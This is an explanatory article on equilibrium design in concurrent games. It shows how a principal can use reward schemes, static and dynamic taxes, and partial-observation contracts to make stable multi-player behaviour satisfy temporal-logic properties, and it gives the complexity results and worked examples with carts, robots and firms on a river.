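# Equilibrium design in concurrent games: the work of Julian Gutierrez and co-authors on shaping incentives

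## The problem: changing payoffs so that stable behaviour is good behaviour

Equilibrium design is a problem on the border of game theory and computer science. Several self-interested players, such as delivery robots or trading programs, share a system and settle into a stable pattern of behaviour, in which no player would gain by being the only one to change. An outsider, called the principal, wants the system to have a certain property and has a limited budget for raising the players' payoffs. The problem is to determine which payments, if any, will give the stable patterns that property.

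Julian Gutierrez, Muhammad Najib, Giuseppe Perelli and Michael Wooldridge, then at Oxford and Gothenburg, posed the problem in *Equilibrium Design for Concurrent Games* (2019), a paper for the CONCUR conference on concurrent systems. The journal article that grew out of it, *Designing Equilibria in Concurrent Games with Social Welfare and Temporal Logic Constraints* (2024), keeps the model but also has the principal consider the players' welfare, measured by either the sum of their payoffs or the payoff of the worst-off player. In the slides for a talk with the same title as the 2019 paper, the four had already named fairer equilibria as a next step.

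### The game and its equilibria

A concurrent game has finitely many players and finitely many states. In each round, all players choose actions simultaneously, and the combination of actions determines the next state. Play continues forever. According to *The Complexity of Pure Strategy Relevant Equilibria in Concurrent Games* (2025), Alur and colleagues introduced the model in the 1990s to describe open systems, in which a program and its environment both make moves.

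Two delivery carts, A and B, share a corridor wide enough for one. In each round, each cart either goes or waits. If only one goes, it gets through. If both go, they jam, and if both wait, the corridor is empty. The game has four states ("A passes", "B passes", "jam", "empty"), and the carts' joint choice determines the next one.

Each player i's preferences are represented by an integer weight w_i(s) for each state s, which the player receives whenever the system is in that state. For example, let a cart receive 1 in the state in which it passes and 0 in the other three. Over an endless run such rewards usually add up to infinity, which makes totals useless for comparison, so the theory uses the mean payoff, the limit of the average of the first n rewards as n grows. (If the averages never settle, the definition takes the lowest value they keep returning to.) Carts that take turns receive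 1/2 each. No finite stretch of play affects the mean payoff, however long it is or however low its rewards, and this property will be important later.

In this work, a strategy is a rule with finite memory and no randomness that gives a player's next action based on what all players have done so far. The players' strategies together determine the whole infinite run, which eventually repeats one cycle forever because each strategy has finite memory.

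A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player can raise its own mean payoff by changing strategy alone. The corridor has several. Taking turns is one, because a cart that goes out of turn only causes a jam and a cart that skips its turn loses a reward. In another, A always goes and B always waits. B earns nothing, but it would earn nothing by going either. In the worst equilibrium, both carts go in every round and jam for ever. Neither gains by changing strategy, because a cart that gives way lets the other through but still earns 0 itself.

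### Saying what the principal wants

The principal's wishes concern whole runs and can be stated in linear temporal logic (LTL). LTL starts from facts about single states, such as "jam", and adds the operators "next" and "until", which can be used to define F ("at some point from now on") and G ("always from now on"). The formula G ¬jam means that the carts never jam. GF means "again and again", so GF a holds if, at every point of the run, cart A passes at some later point.

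Much of what designers want from a system that runs for ever has this recurring form, and a fragment of LTL called GR(1), for "general reactivity of rank 1", contains little else. Its formulas look like this:

(GF ψ₁ ∧ … ∧ GF ψₘ) → (GF φ₁ ∧ … ∧ GF φₙ)

Each ψ and φ describes a single state. If all the conditions on the left recur for ever, all those on the right must too. A typical example is "if requests keep coming, answers keep coming". The requirement that both carts get through again and again is a GR(1) formula with nothing on the left. "Jams eventually stop" can also be written in this form, with GF jam on the left and something impossible on the right, since the formula then holds exactly when jams do not recur for ever. "The carts never jam" cannot, because a single jam in the first round violates G ¬jam, while no finite opening stretch of the run affects whether a GR(1) formula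 holds or what the mean payoff is.

### Finding bad equilibria

The usual way to test a design against such a formula is model checking, in which a program examines every run the system could produce. *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* (2020), by the same four authors, argues that when players are self-interested, a run is of little use to a designer if it depends on some player choosing irrationally, so the runs worth examining are those that rational players could produce. Rational verification is model checking with that restriction. Given a game and a formula, it checks whether the formula holds on some Nash equilibrium, or on every one. In the corridor, the wish that both carts keep getting through holds on at least one equilibrium, taking turns, but not on every one, because the permanent jam is also an equilibrium.

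Game theory offers many notions of stability, some stricter than Nash equilibrium. A strong equilibrium, for instance, must also withstand groups of players who deviate together. Gutierrez and colleagues claim only that Nash equilibrium is a natural place to start. They built a tool, the Equilibrium Verification Environment (EVE), which takes a description of a system whose players have LTL formulas as goals and checks whether another LTL formula holds in some or every equilibrium.

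How hard equilibrium design is depends heavily on the kind of goal. Computer scientists express this difficulty in complexity classes, four of which recur in the results. For a problem in NP, every "yes" answer has a certificate that a computer can check in time bounded by a power of the input's size n, though finding the certificate may take far longer. The second level of the polynomial hierarchy, written Σ₂ᴾ, contains questions of the form "is there a choice that works against every reply?", where even checking a proposed choice means searching through the replies. A problem in PSPACE needs memory bounded by a power of n but may need exponential time. A problem in 2EXPTIME can be solved in doubly exponential time, on the order of 2 to the power 2ⁿ steps, which is about four billion at n = 5 and about eighteen billion billion at n = 6. Each class contains the ones before it, and a problem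 is "complete" for a class if it is in the class and is as hard as any problem there.

Rational verification is 2EXPTIME-complete when the players' goals are LTL formulas. Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues (2022) showed in *On the Complexity of Rational Verification* that simpler goals make the problem much easier. If the players have mean-payoff goals, checking whether some equilibrium satisfies an LTL property is PSPACE-complete, and for a GR(1) property it is NP-complete. The complexity drops because checking whether a player would deviate requires solving a two-player game between that player and all the others combined. Solving this game is 2EXPTIME-complete with LTL goals but far easier with mean payoffs. Equilibrium design is easier for the same reason, since its players also have mean-payoff goals.

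A verifier can establish that the carts may jam for ever and produce strategies under which they do, but it leaves the carts' incentives as they were. Someone still has to change the game to prevent the jam.

### Reward schemes

The principal's one instrument is a table of extra payments. A reward scheme κ ("subsidy scheme" in the 2019 paper) sets a payment κ_i(s) for each player i and each state s, and the player's weight in that state rises from w_i(s) to

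w_i(s) + κ_i(s).

If a state is worth 1 to a player and the scheme adds 2, the player now receives 3 there. Payments are whole numbers and never negative, so the principal cannot fine anyone and can draw a player away from a state only by making other states more attractive. A payment also cannot depend on how the system reached the state. The principal takes an existing game, knows all of it, and may only add to its payoffs, whereas in mechanism design, the branch of economics nearest to this problem, the designer writes the game.

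The cost of a scheme is the sum of all the entries in the table:

cost(κ) = Σ_i Σ_s κ_i(s), over all players i and all states s.

A scheme is admissible if its cost does not exceed the budget β. This limit makes the problem interesting because, as Gutierrez and colleagues remark, a principal with unlimited funds could always induce the players to satisfy any property that some run of the system satisfies.

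The budget limits the sum of the entries in the payment table, not the total that the principal hands over. Each entry counts once towards the cost, but the player collects it at every visit to the state. A payment of 2 in a state that recurs every fourth round costs 2 by the definition, yet after a million rounds the player has received 500,000. An entry for a state that the players never visit also counts in full, although nobody ever collects it. The journal article suggests that the budget may stand for money or for a scarce resource such as time or energy. It is a poor measure of running expenses, but it suits a principal who pays once to install an incentive that then keeps working, or who wants to interfere with the original payoffs as little as possible.

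The papers use two standards of success, both taken from a 2013 study of taxes in Boolean games by Wooldridge and others. In what follows, (G, κ) is the game G after the scheme κ has changed its payoffs, and φ is the principal's formula.

- Weak implementation: within the budget there is a scheme κ such that at least one Nash equilibrium of (G, κ) produces a run that satisfies φ.
- Strong implementation: within the budget there is a scheme κ such that (G, κ) has at least one Nash equilibrium, and every Nash equilibrium of (G, κ) produces a run that satisfies φ.

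The requirement that an equilibrium exist rules out a trivial solution. If a game has no Nash equilibrium, "every equilibrium satisfies φ" is true for any φ, so without the requirement a principal could succeed by removing every equilibrium. For example, suppose that one player earns a reward when two choices match and the other when they differ. If the players cannot randomise, each could exploit any fixed strategy of the other, so the game has no Nash equilibrium.

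Weak implementation shows that good behaviour can be stable, but not that the players will adopt it. In the corridor, a scheme of zeros achieves weak implementation because carts that take turns are already in equilibrium, but the carts may still jam for ever. Weak implementation is enough if the principal can also recommend an equilibrium and expect the players to follow it, since no player gains by being the only one to refuse. Without that influence, only strong implementation offers any assurance. Strong implementation also depends less on using Nash equilibrium as the standard of stability. Stricter notions such as strong equilibrium keep only some of the Nash equilibria, so a property that holds on all Nash equilibria also holds on those that remain, if any. A weak implementation may rely on an equilibrium that the stricter notion excludes.

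### Two robots on a grid

The journal article's main example has two robots on a grid three cells wide and two high, with coordinates running from (0,0) to (2,1). A robot moves one cell at a time in any direction, including diagonally, and cannot stand still. Robot A moves back and forth forever between the corners (0,0) and (2,1), and robot B does the same between (2,0) and (0,1). Each move uses 1 unit of a robot's energy, and a robot earns 3 when it reaches one of its corners after visiting the other.

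Opposite corners are two moves apart, and a robot can travel between them through either middle cell, (1,0) or (1,1). On both routes it gets −1 for the first move and −1 + 3 = 2 for the second. A round trip therefore gives it −1 + 2 − 1 + 2 = 2 over four moves, an average of 1/2 per move, and no robot can do better.

The principal wants the robots not to keep colliding. If A always travels through (1,0) and B through (1,1), they never meet. If both always travel through (1,1), they meet there on every crossing. Both cases are Nash equilibria, and each robot still averages 1/2 in the second because collisions don't lower the robots' payoffs in the model. Weak implementation again requires no change to the payoffs, and the task is to eliminate the bad equilibria.

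Gutierrez and colleagues do so with small bonuses. They add one unit to each of the two moves that take A from (1,0) to a corner, so that these moves bring 3 where they used to bring 2. A's average now depends on its route:

| Robot A's round trip | Rewards over four moves | Average |
|---|---|---|
| through (1,0) both ways | −1 + 3 − 1 + 3 | 1 |
| through (1,0) one way, (1,1) the other | −1 + 3 − 1 + 2 | 3/4 |
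| through (1,1) both ways | −1 + 2 − 1 + 2 | 1/2 |

A can secure an average of 1 whatever B does, so in every equilibrium A gets at least 1 and eventually travels through (1,0) in both directions. Two similar bonuses make B travel through (1,1). A's preferred route uses (0,0), (1,0) and (2,1), and B's uses (2,0), (1,1) and (0,1). These routes share no cell, so the robots cannot meet on them however their trips are timed.

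An equilibrium run may begin with any finite amount of wandering, including collisions, because this does not affect the mean payoff. The scheme therefore guarantees only that collisions eventually stop, which is a GR(1) property. This guarantee also depends on the strategies having finite memory. A robot with unlimited memory could take the wrong route ever more rarely, say on trips 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, without lowering its long-run average, and so might collide infinitely often in equilibrium. With finite memory, the run ends in a repeating cycle, so any recurring detour happens at a steady rate and brings the average below 1.

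The total paid out also far exceeds the budget, which counts the bonuses as only four units. A and B each collect two extra units on every round trip, so together they receive one extra unit per step for as long as the system runs.

The figure of four counts bonuses in the robots' separate diagrams, where each robot has six positions and the payoffs are attached to moves. The formal cost is a sum over the states of the game, which is the product of the two diagrams, so each state records the positions of both robots. The article leaves the conversion to the reader, but a straightforward version moves the payoffs from moves to states by splitting each corner in two, according to the middle cell from which the robot arrived. Each robot then has eight positions. A bonus that A receives regardless of B's position needs a separate entry for each of B's eight positions, so with four bonuses the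 table sums to 32.

The principal could bring the sum back to four by paying only in the joint states that the intended run visits, but each robot would then control whether the other gets its bonus. Suppose that both robots travel through (1,1) and collide on every crossing, and that B will switch to (1,0) for good as soon as A changes its route. If A changes, it collects one bonus on that trip and none afterwards, because B is no longer where the table requires it to be. A's average stays at 1/2. B gains nothing by changing its route either, since its bonus depends on A being on the other route. The collisions are therefore an equilibrium again, sustained by B's threat to switch, and the cheaper table achieves only weak implementation, which the principal already had without paying any bonuses.

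## How a reward scheme is found, and what it costs

Gutierrez and colleagues search for runs of the game that the threat of retaliation could deter every player from leaving. They can't test every set of strategies one by one, because strategies may use any finite amount of memory and so even a small game has infinitely many sets. Ummels and Wojtczak had already shown, in *The Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Limit-Average Games* (2011), that whether retaliation can hold players to a run can be checked by comparing numbers.

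### What keeps a player on a run

The punishment value pun_i(s) is the most that player i can secure from state s when all the others play against it. The others fix their strategy first, and player i then plays its best response. This order matters because the players cannot randomise. In the game where one player wins if their choices match and the other wins if they differ, each can win every round against a strategy it knows. If a win is worth 1, both have a punishment value of 1. No run gives both players 1, so the game has no equilibrium.

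Now suppose that a run prescribes a joint move at some state. Player i can choose any of its own actions while the others keep to theirs, and each choice leads to a next state. The joint move is z-secure for player i if none of these next states has a punishment value above z for that player. Gutierrez and colleagues prove that a run ending in a repeating cycle is the outcome of a Nash equilibrium exactly when every player i has a threshold z_i, taken from its punishment values, with

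pun_i(t) ≤ z_i ≤ pay_i(π)

for every state t that player i can reach by a single choice of its own along the run π. Here pay_i(π) is the player's mean payoff on the run.

One direction is simple. If player i could deviate to a state from which it could secure more than the run gives it, it would do so, because the rewards collected before then do not affect its average. For the other direction, Gutierrez and colleagues construct strategies in which everyone follows the run. If exactly one player departs from it, the rest switch permanently to a strategy that holds the deviator down to its punishment value. These strategies need finite memory, since a player must remember only its place in the cycle and who deviated. Carrying out the threat may leave the punishers worse off, but Nash equilibrium does not rule out such threats.

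In the corridor, a cart can hold the other's payoff to 0 by always going, so every punishment value is 0. Since no run gives a cart a payoff below 0, every run that ends in a cycle is an equilibrium outcome, including the permanent jam.

The principal can end the jams with a single reward, paying cart A 1 in the state "B passes". Whatever B does next, A can then earn 1 by doing the opposite, because A earns 1 whether A or B passes. This raises A's punishment value to 1, so A averages 1 in every equilibrium and the jams eventually stop. The reward doesn't protect cart B in the same way, and A passing for ever is still an equilibrium.

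### Searching for a scheme

If the payment table has m entries, one for each pair of player and state, the unspent part of the budget β can count as one more. The number of admissible schemes is then the number of ways to split β units among m + 1 entries:

C(β + m, m).

Two players, three states and a budget of 4 give C(10, 6) = 210 schemes. The corridor has eight pairs, so a budget of 1 allows nine schemes, but a budget of 1,000 allows about 26 billion billion. Writing down any one of them takes only eight short numbers, however, and the algorithm for weak implementation exploits this by guessing a scheme and then checking it:

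1. Guess a scheme κ within the budget, a state for each player, and for each player a memoryless strategy with which the others would punish it.
2. Add the payments in κ to the players' weights.
3. Compute each player's punishment value at its guessed state and use it as the threshold z_i.
4. Delete every joint move that is not z_i-secure for some player i.
5. Look in what remains for a run that satisfies φ and pays every player i at least z_i. Accept if there is one.

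The third step is fast because, once the punishers have fixed a memoryless strategy, the punished player faces an ordinary graph and only has to find the cycle with the highest average reward. A poor guess at the punishment makes deviation look more profitable than it is, so the algorithm deletes too many moves and may miss an equilibrium, but it never accepts a false one. If an equilibrium exists, another guess will find it.

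As printed in the 2019 paper and the journal article, the fourth step also deletes every state s with pun_i(s) ≤ z_i for some player i. This rule would delete the whole corridor, where every punishment value and threshold is 0. The inequality should be reversed to match the theorem. Even then the rule is unnecessary, because secure moves never lead to a state where a player's punishment value exceeds the threshold, and Ummels and Wojtczak delete only moves.

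### The price of a richer language

The language of the principal's property determines how hard the fifth step is. For LTL, Gutierrez and colleagues use an extension of the logic that can also express statements about mean payoffs. They check whether some run satisfies

φ ∧ (mp(1) ≥ z₁) ∧ … ∧ (mp(n) ≥ zₙ),

where mp(i) is player i's mean payoff. This check needs only polynomial memory, and so does trying out every guess in turn, which puts weak implementation in PSPACE. It cannot be easier in general. With one player, weights of 0 everywhere and no budget, every run is an equilibrium, and the problem becomes ordinary model checking, which is already PSPACE-complete for LTL.

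GR(1) properties depend only on which states recur, so the search is for a suitable cycle. Gutierrez and colleagues describe the cycle by a linear program, a set of linear inequalities that a computer can solve in polynomial time. The program has a variable x_e for each edge e of the graph of remaining moves, which stands for the number of times the cycle uses that edge. Write s(e) for the state where e starts and w′_i for player i's weights after the payments. The conditions are:

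- x_e ≥ 0 for every edge, and the x_e add up to at least 1;
- at each state, the x_e of the incoming edges and those of the outgoing edges have the same sum;
- for each player i, Σ_e (w′_i(s(e)) − z_i) · x_e ≥ 0.

The last constraint requires the player to average at least its threshold over the cycle. Another constraint encodes the property, which is a GR(1) formula. The formula holds if some condition on its left eventually stops recurring or if every condition on its right recurs. The algorithm therefore tries one linear program for each condition on the left, in which the edges from states satisfying that condition total 0, and one for the right, in which the edges from states satisfying each condition total at least 1.

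The equations in the printed program make the edges balance at each state, but they omit the requirement that the edges form one connected cycle. Suppose that a third player, who earns nothing anywhere, sends the system to state L or state R, and that neither state can be reached from the other. L pays player 1 two units a round and player 2 nothing, and R does the reverse. Player 2 can leave L, and player 1 can leave R, for an exit that pays both of them 1 a round for ever. The principal wants the system not to remain in the exit. No equilibrium achieves this, because player 2 would leave L and player 1 would leave R. Yet with thresholds of 1 for these two players and 0 for the third, the program has a solution that uses the loop at L once and the loop at R once. Both players then average exactly 1, although no run can contain both loops.

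To fix this, the algorithm also guesses the set of edges that the cycle will use. It checks that the run can reach this set and that the edges are connected, then solves the program with x_e ≥ 1 on the set and x_e = 0 elsewhere. Once the solution is scaled up to whole numbers, there is always a closed tour that uses each edge e exactly x_e times, because the edges are balanced and connected. The guess is short and the checks are fast, so the problem stays in NP.

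Ummels and Wojtczak handle the difficulty differently, by solving their program separately within each region whose states can all reach one another. Their run may alternate between separate cycles, staying longer each time so that the moves between cycles stop affecting the average. Players with finite memory cannot produce such a run, because it never becomes periodic, so in the model of Gutierrez and colleagues the edges themselves must be connected. The LTL check has the same problem, since it too accepts runs that never become periodic. A search that follows one cycle step by step and keeps running totals of the rewards avoids the problem and still needs only polynomial memory.

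Ummels and Wojtczak proved that deciding whether a game has any equilibrium without randomisation is NP-complete, even if all rewards are 0 or 1. This gives another proof that equilibrium design is NP-hard, because it contains their problem as the case where the property always holds and the budget is 0. Their proof encodes a logical formula made of clauses such as "X or not Y" as a game. Each variable has its own player, and player 0 cycles through the clauses forever, picking one alternative from each. When player 0 picks X, player X misses a reward. When player 0 picks "not X", player X may end the game, after which player X earns 1 a round and player 0 earns nothing. If player 0 keeps picking both X and "not X", player X does better by ending the game. Player 0 can therefore earn 1 a round in equilibrium exactly when consistent choices satisfy every clause. To make this a question about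 whether an equilibrium exists, Ummels and Wojtczak let player 0 choose at the start between this game and another that has no equilibrium but in which player 0 always earns 1 a round.

### Ruling out every bad equilibrium

For strong implementation, Gutierrez and colleagues keep the first four steps and replace the fifth with two checks, that some remaining run pays every player at least its threshold and that no such run violates φ. The printed algorithm makes both checks for only one guessed set of thresholds, which is not enough. Suppose two players each choose "left" or "right" once. They each earn 2 a round if both choose left, 1 if both choose right and nothing if they differ. The principal wants both to choose left. With thresholds of 2, the algorithm accepts, because the run where both choose left passes and the run where both choose right is excluded for paying each player only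 1. But both choosing right is also an equilibrium, since a player who deviates alone earns nothing, and the second check would have found it with thresholds of 1.

The proof of the complexity result avoids this mistake by considering every possible set of thresholds. A run is bad for a GR(1) property if all the conditions on the left recur and at least one on the right does not. (The article puts these two requirements into separate linear programs, but the same cycle must meet both.) Finding a bad equilibrium is an NP problem, so confirming that there is none means excluding every possible certificate. The question of whether some scheme leaves no bad equilibrium is therefore in Σ₂ᴾ. A principal who has found a weak implementation can prove it to others with a short certificate, but nobody knows a general way to do this for a strong one. For LTL, the additional check does not change the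 complexity class, because an algorithm with polynomial memory can work through all thresholds and all runs.

To show that strong implementation is also at least as hard as every problem in Σ₂ᴾ, Gutierrez and colleagues encode the question of whether some setting of the variables x makes a formula true for every setting of the variables y. The reward scheme represents x, and a hostile player chooses y. By definition, a reward scheme can only add rewards, but in their construction a payment for a variable removes a reward wherever that variable appears negated, so the lower bound is less secure than the upper bound.

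### The cheapest budget

A principal with unlimited funds can weakly implement any property that some run satisfies, by raising each player's reward in every state to that player's highest existing reward. Each player then receives the same payoff on every run, so every run is an equilibrium. In the corridor this costs 6.

Strong implementation can be impossible however large the budget. For example, suppose a single player moves freely between two states, and the principal wants it to visit both again and again. If one state has a higher reward, the player does best to stay there. If the rewards are equal, it loses nothing by staying in either.

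If a sufficient budget exists, Gutierrez and colleagues find the smallest one by binary search. They test whether half the maximum is enough, then test a quarter or three quarters depending on the result, and continue halving the range. With 2ⁿ possible budgets, this takes about n tests. For weak implementation with GR(1) properties, each test is an NP problem, and finding the smallest budget is complete for FPᴺᴾ, the class of problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve with the help of an NP solver.

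The matching lower bound follows by reduction from the travelling salesman problem. A single player earns less on more expensive roads, and can always move to a state where it earns as much as on a free road and stay there. To keep the player visiting every city forever, the principal must refund the cost of each road on the tour, so the smallest sufficient budget equals the cost of the cheapest tour.

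Two related questions are whether a given budget is the smallest that suffices and whether only one scheme achieves it. If the principal wants every equilibrium in the corridor to be free of jams in the long run, the smallest budget is 1. The scheme is not unique, because paying B to watch A pass works equally well. A budget is the smallest if a suitable scheme exists within it but not within one unit less. Checking this combines an NP question with the complement of one, which places the problem in the class Dᴾ. To test uniqueness, the algorithm finds the smallest budget and then looks for two different schemes at that cost. This places the weak version in Δ₂ᴾ, the class of yes-or-no questions that a fast algorithm can settle with an NP solver. The strong versions lie one level higher.

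Gutierrez and colleagues had all of these results in 2019, and the journal article retains them:

| Question | LTL, weak or strong | GR(1), weak | GR(1), strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a scheme within the budget? | PSPACE | NP | Σ₂ᴾ |
| What is the cheapest budget? | FPSPACE | FPᴺᴾ | FP with a Σ₂ᴾ solver |
| Is b the cheapest budget? | PSPACE | Dᴾ | D₂ᴾ |
| Is the cheapest scheme unique? | PSPACE | Δ₂ᴾ | Δ₃ᴾ |

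According to the two papers, each problem is complete for the class shown. FPSPACE is the version of PSPACE for questions whose answer is a number rather than yes or no.

### A floor under the players' welfare

A scheme can satisfy the principal's property and still leave some players badly off. In the journal article, Gutierrez and colleagues therefore add a threshold t for either utilitarian welfare (the sum of the mean payoffs) or egalitarian welfare (the lowest of them). The sum can be high even if the principal spends the whole budget on one player. They defend the egalitarian measure with John Rawls's veil of ignorance, since the players do not know in advance which scheme the principal will choose. They also give the practical reason that if one of the grid robots used 2 units of energy per move, it would average −1/2 in equilibrium and run out of energy, whatever the other robot gained.

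Under their definition, a scheme qualifies if it implements the property φ, weakly or strongly, and every Nash equilibrium of the changed game has welfare of at least t. In their proofs for weak implementation, however, they look for only one run that meets the threshold. For the utilitarian measure, they add a dummy player whose reward in each state is the sum of everyone else's, then look for an equilibrium run that satisfies φ and gives the dummy at least t. For the egalitarian measure, they require one run to give every player at least t.

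The two readings give different answers in the corridor example. With a budget of 0, a utilitarian threshold of 1 and the property that both carts keep getting through, the proof's test succeeds because carts that take turns earn 1/2 each, but the definition is not met because the permanent jam is an equilibrium with welfare 0. Gutierrez and colleagues had already used the dummy player in their 2022 work on rational verification. The construction is correct there because they ask only whether some equilibrium reaches the threshold.

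The formula for strong implementation with LTL has a related gap. It requires φ only of equilibria whose welfare is at least t. With the same budget and threshold, and with "jams eventually stop" as the property, the unchanged corridor would satisfy the formula, because the permanent jam has welfare below t and is therefore not required to satisfy φ. To match the definition, the formula should require every equilibrium to satisfy φ and have welfare of at least t.

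Most of the stated complexity results still hold under this stricter check. For LTL, an algorithm with polynomial memory can also search for an equilibrium with welfare below the floor t, so both the weak and the strong versions remain PSPACE-complete. For GR(1), strong implementation already requires searching all equilibria, and the welfare condition adds only one more linear inequality, so the problem remains in Σ₂ᴾ.

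Weak implementation with GR(1) is the exception. The proof of NP-completeness applies only if the definition requires some equilibrium that both satisfies the property and reaches the threshold. For the floor as defined, the same reasoning shows only that the problem is in Σ₂ᴾ, and it is unlikely to be in NP. An example is the game of clauses from Ummels and Wojtczak with an added bystander, who makes no choices and loses 1 whenever player 0 earns 1. Suppose the budget and the egalitarian threshold are both 0 and the property always holds. The game always has an equilibrium, because only one player chooses at a time. All its equilibria respect the floor exactly when player 0 can never earn 1 a round in equilibrium, which means that the logical formula has no solution. If the problem were in NP, every unsolvable formula would have a short proof that it is unsolvable, which most complexity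 theorists believe is false.

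## Taxes, history-dependent incentives and norms

A reward scheme can guarantee that jams eventually stop, but no budget is large enough to guarantee that the carts never jam. As with the robots on the grid, adding a jam to the start of an equilibrium run produces another equilibrium run, because the averages stay the same and neither cart could secure a higher average by avoiding that jam. "The carts never jam" is a safety property, which means that once it is violated, nothing that happens later can restore it. Payments that depend only on the current state cannot always enforce such properties when players care about long-run averages.

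Fines do no better than payments. If a cart cares only about its average, taking 1 from it in the state "jam" has the same effect on its behaviour as paying it 1 in each of the other three states, because the two schemes differ by a constant 1 per round. No fine is large enough to rule out every jam, because a run with enough passes between jams still gives each cart an average of at least 0, the most that a cart can secure against another that always goes. To rule out every jam, the principal needs incentives that depend on the past, or some other kind of power over the players.

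### Taxes on players with goals

The work on taxes began with players who choose only once. In a Boolean game, each player controls some true-or-false variables and has a goal, a logical formula about all the variables. *Incentive engineering for Boolean games* (Wooldridge, Endriss and colleagues, 2013) gives every choice a cost and lets a principal add taxes. Players want first to achieve their goals and only then to keep their expenses low, so no tax can make a player give up a goal that it can achieve. Wooldridge and colleagues give the example of someone whose goal is to stay alive, who will choose to do so at any level of tax.

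In their example, player 1 wants q to be true but does not control it. Player 2 controls q and r and wants at least one of them to be true. Making q true costs 10 and everything else is free, so player 2 makes only r true and player 1 does not achieve its goal. If the principal puts a tax of 11 on making r true, player 2 makes q true instead because it is cheaper, and both players achieve their goals. Player 2 bears the cost of 10, and the principal collects nothing because player 2 leaves r false. But no tax could induce player 2 to make both variables false.

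Hyland, Gutierrez and Wooldridge (2023), in *Incentive Engineering for Concurrent Games*, carried these preferences over to games that run for ever. Player i now has an LTL goal γ_i, and its utility on a run ρ is

u_i(ρ) = 1 + c*_i − C_i(ρ) if ρ satisfies γ_i, and −C_i(ρ) otherwise.

C_i(ρ) is the player's long-run average cost, taxes included, and c*_i is the most a single round can cost it. A player that achieves its goal therefore gets at least 1, and one that fails gets at most 0.

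If the principal wants at least one equilibrium to satisfy its own LTL property, it can tax the players so that every choice in every state costs the same. All runs then cost a player the same, so the taxed game has exactly the same equilibria as the game without costs. No other tax can add equilibria, because if a set of strategies is not an equilibrium of the cost-free game, some player could switch from missing its goal to achieving it, and would do so under any tax. So the principal only has to check whether the cost-free game has an equilibrium with the property. This is rational verification with LTL goals, which is 2EXPTIME-complete, whereas the corresponding design problem for players with only mean payoffs is in PSPACE.

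In the earlier sections, the principal could also achieve a weak implementation by levelling the payoffs, which made every run an equilibrium. Here the goals still matter after the payoffs are levelled, so even a principal with unlimited power to tax may fail.

### Taxes with a memory

The uniform tax is static, meaning that it depends only on the current state and the players' joint choice. A dynamic tax comes from a finite-state machine that reads the players' choices and issues a new tax table each round. Dynamic taxes achieve no more than static ones if the principal needs only one good equilibrium, but they can succeed where static taxes fail if every equilibrium must be good.

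The corridor needs a machine with only two states. It charges nothing before the first jam and charges both carts 2 a round for ever afterwards. Suppose that each cart maximises only its average payoff. On any run with a jam, a cart averages at most 1 − 2 = −1. It could have prevented the jam and averaged at least 0 by always waiting, so no equilibrium contains a jam. Taking turns remains an equilibrium, because a cart that goes out of turn triggers the charge. Hyland and colleagues prove the general point with a similar small game, in which static taxes remove none of the equilibria where the players visit a forbidden state a finite number of times, while a dynamic tax removes them all.

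The same machine fails if each cart's first goal is to keep getting through. Suppose the carts plan to jam once and then take turns, and if either departs from this plan, the other will go in every round from then on. A cart that waited in the first round would escape the tax but never get through, so it prefers to jam and pay. It would do so under any other tax scheme, with or without memory.

Hyland and colleagues characterise what taxes can remove by drawing a graph of possible deviations, an approach that Harrenstein, Turrini and Wooldridge (2017), in *Characterising the manipulability of Boolean games*, had taken for one-shot games. Each point is a strategy profile, that is, one strategy for every player. An arrow leads from one profile to another if a single player's change of strategy alters the run and does not cost that player a goal it had achieved. Taxes can eliminate a finite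 set of profiles, so that none of them is an equilibrium, exactly when some finite graph of this kind meets two conditions:

- every profile in the set has an arrow leading out of it;
- every cycle of arrows involves at least two players.

Profiles that produce the same run count as one point on a cycle, because the principal observes the players' actions and not their strategies.

The second condition excludes cases where a single player would have to prefer each run in a cycle to the one before it, which is impossible. Two players can sustain a cycle because each has its own preferences. If each chooses heads or tails, the principal can tax player 1 when the choices differ and player 2 when they match, so none of the four outcomes is stable. If only player 1 could choose, it would settle on the side with the lower tax.

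When the conditions hold, suitable taxes charge each player in proportion to the number of its own moves still ahead in the graph, so each move it makes lowers its tax. (The formula in the printed proof mistakenly makes the tax rise with each move.) A machine can apply these taxes because any two different runs diverge after finitely many rounds, and it can charge them differently from then on.

A principal can therefore make every equilibrium good if the cost-free game has a good equilibrium and taxes can eliminate all its bad ones. A game usually has infinitely many bad equilibria, but the graph condition covers only finite sets. It applies directly if the players' memory has a fixed limit. Taxes can sometimes eliminate an infinite set, as the two-state machine in the corridor shows, but in general a tax scheme might need infinite memory. Hyland and colleagues show that the problem is 2EXPTIME-hard,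 leave open whether 2EXPTIME is also an upper bound, and conjecture that it is not.

### When the principal sees only part of the game

A dynamic tax assumes that the principal observes every action. In *Principal-Agent Boolean Games*, a second paper from 2023, Hyland, Gutierrez and Wooldridge returned to one-shot games and dropped this assumption. They compare the principal to an employer who can inspect a building only occasionally and wonders why the cleaner would work at any other time. Their principal sees only some of the variables and offers a contract that pays each player according to the values of those variables.

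Such a contract can still control a hidden choice if that choice depends on a visible one. In one of their examples, the principal wants player 2 to set its variable to true and does not care what player 1 chooses, but it can see only player 1's variable. Player 1's cost is 10 for true and 1 for false. Player 2's cost is 1 if it matches player 1 and 2 if it does not. Neither player has a goal that could fail, so both minimise their costs and choose false. If the principal offers player 1 more than 9 extra for choosing true, player 1 chooses true and player 2 matches it.

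The original costs also matter under partial observation, because the principal cannot level them out when it cannot tell some choices apart. Hyland and colleagues prove that finding a contract under which some equilibrium is good is Σ₂ᴾ-complete, while finding one that makes all equilibria good is Σ₃ᴾ-complete, one level higher. The second result contradicted one in the 2013 paper on taxes, whose authors confirmed their error.

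### Two firms on a river

*Incentive Design for Rational Agents* (2024), by Hyland, Mittelmann and colleagues including Wooldridge and Perelli but not Gutierrez, changes the players' goals. It uses a version of LTL in which a formula has a value between −1 and 1 on each run. For example, the value of "always x" is the lowest value x takes during the run. Each player tries to maximise the value of its own formula, and the principal wants the value of another formula to reach a given threshold. The principal provides incentives by setting certain variables, such as tax rates, in steps of a fixed size.

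In their example, two firms operate upstream of a village. In each round, each firm either cleans its waste water and makes a profit of 0.2, or discharges it untreated and makes 0.4. Pollution rises by one unit if both firms discharge untreated water, stays level if one does, and falls by one unit if neither does. If pollution reaches k units, the river is permanently ruined. Without taxes, there is an equilibrium in which both firms discharge untreated water in every round and ruin the river after k rounds.

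The regulator wants the water to stay perfectly clean. The river starts clean, so it is enough that at least one firm cleans in every round. A tax of 0.6 on discharging turns the profit of 0.4 into a loss of 0.2, and the regulator can apply it in three ways:

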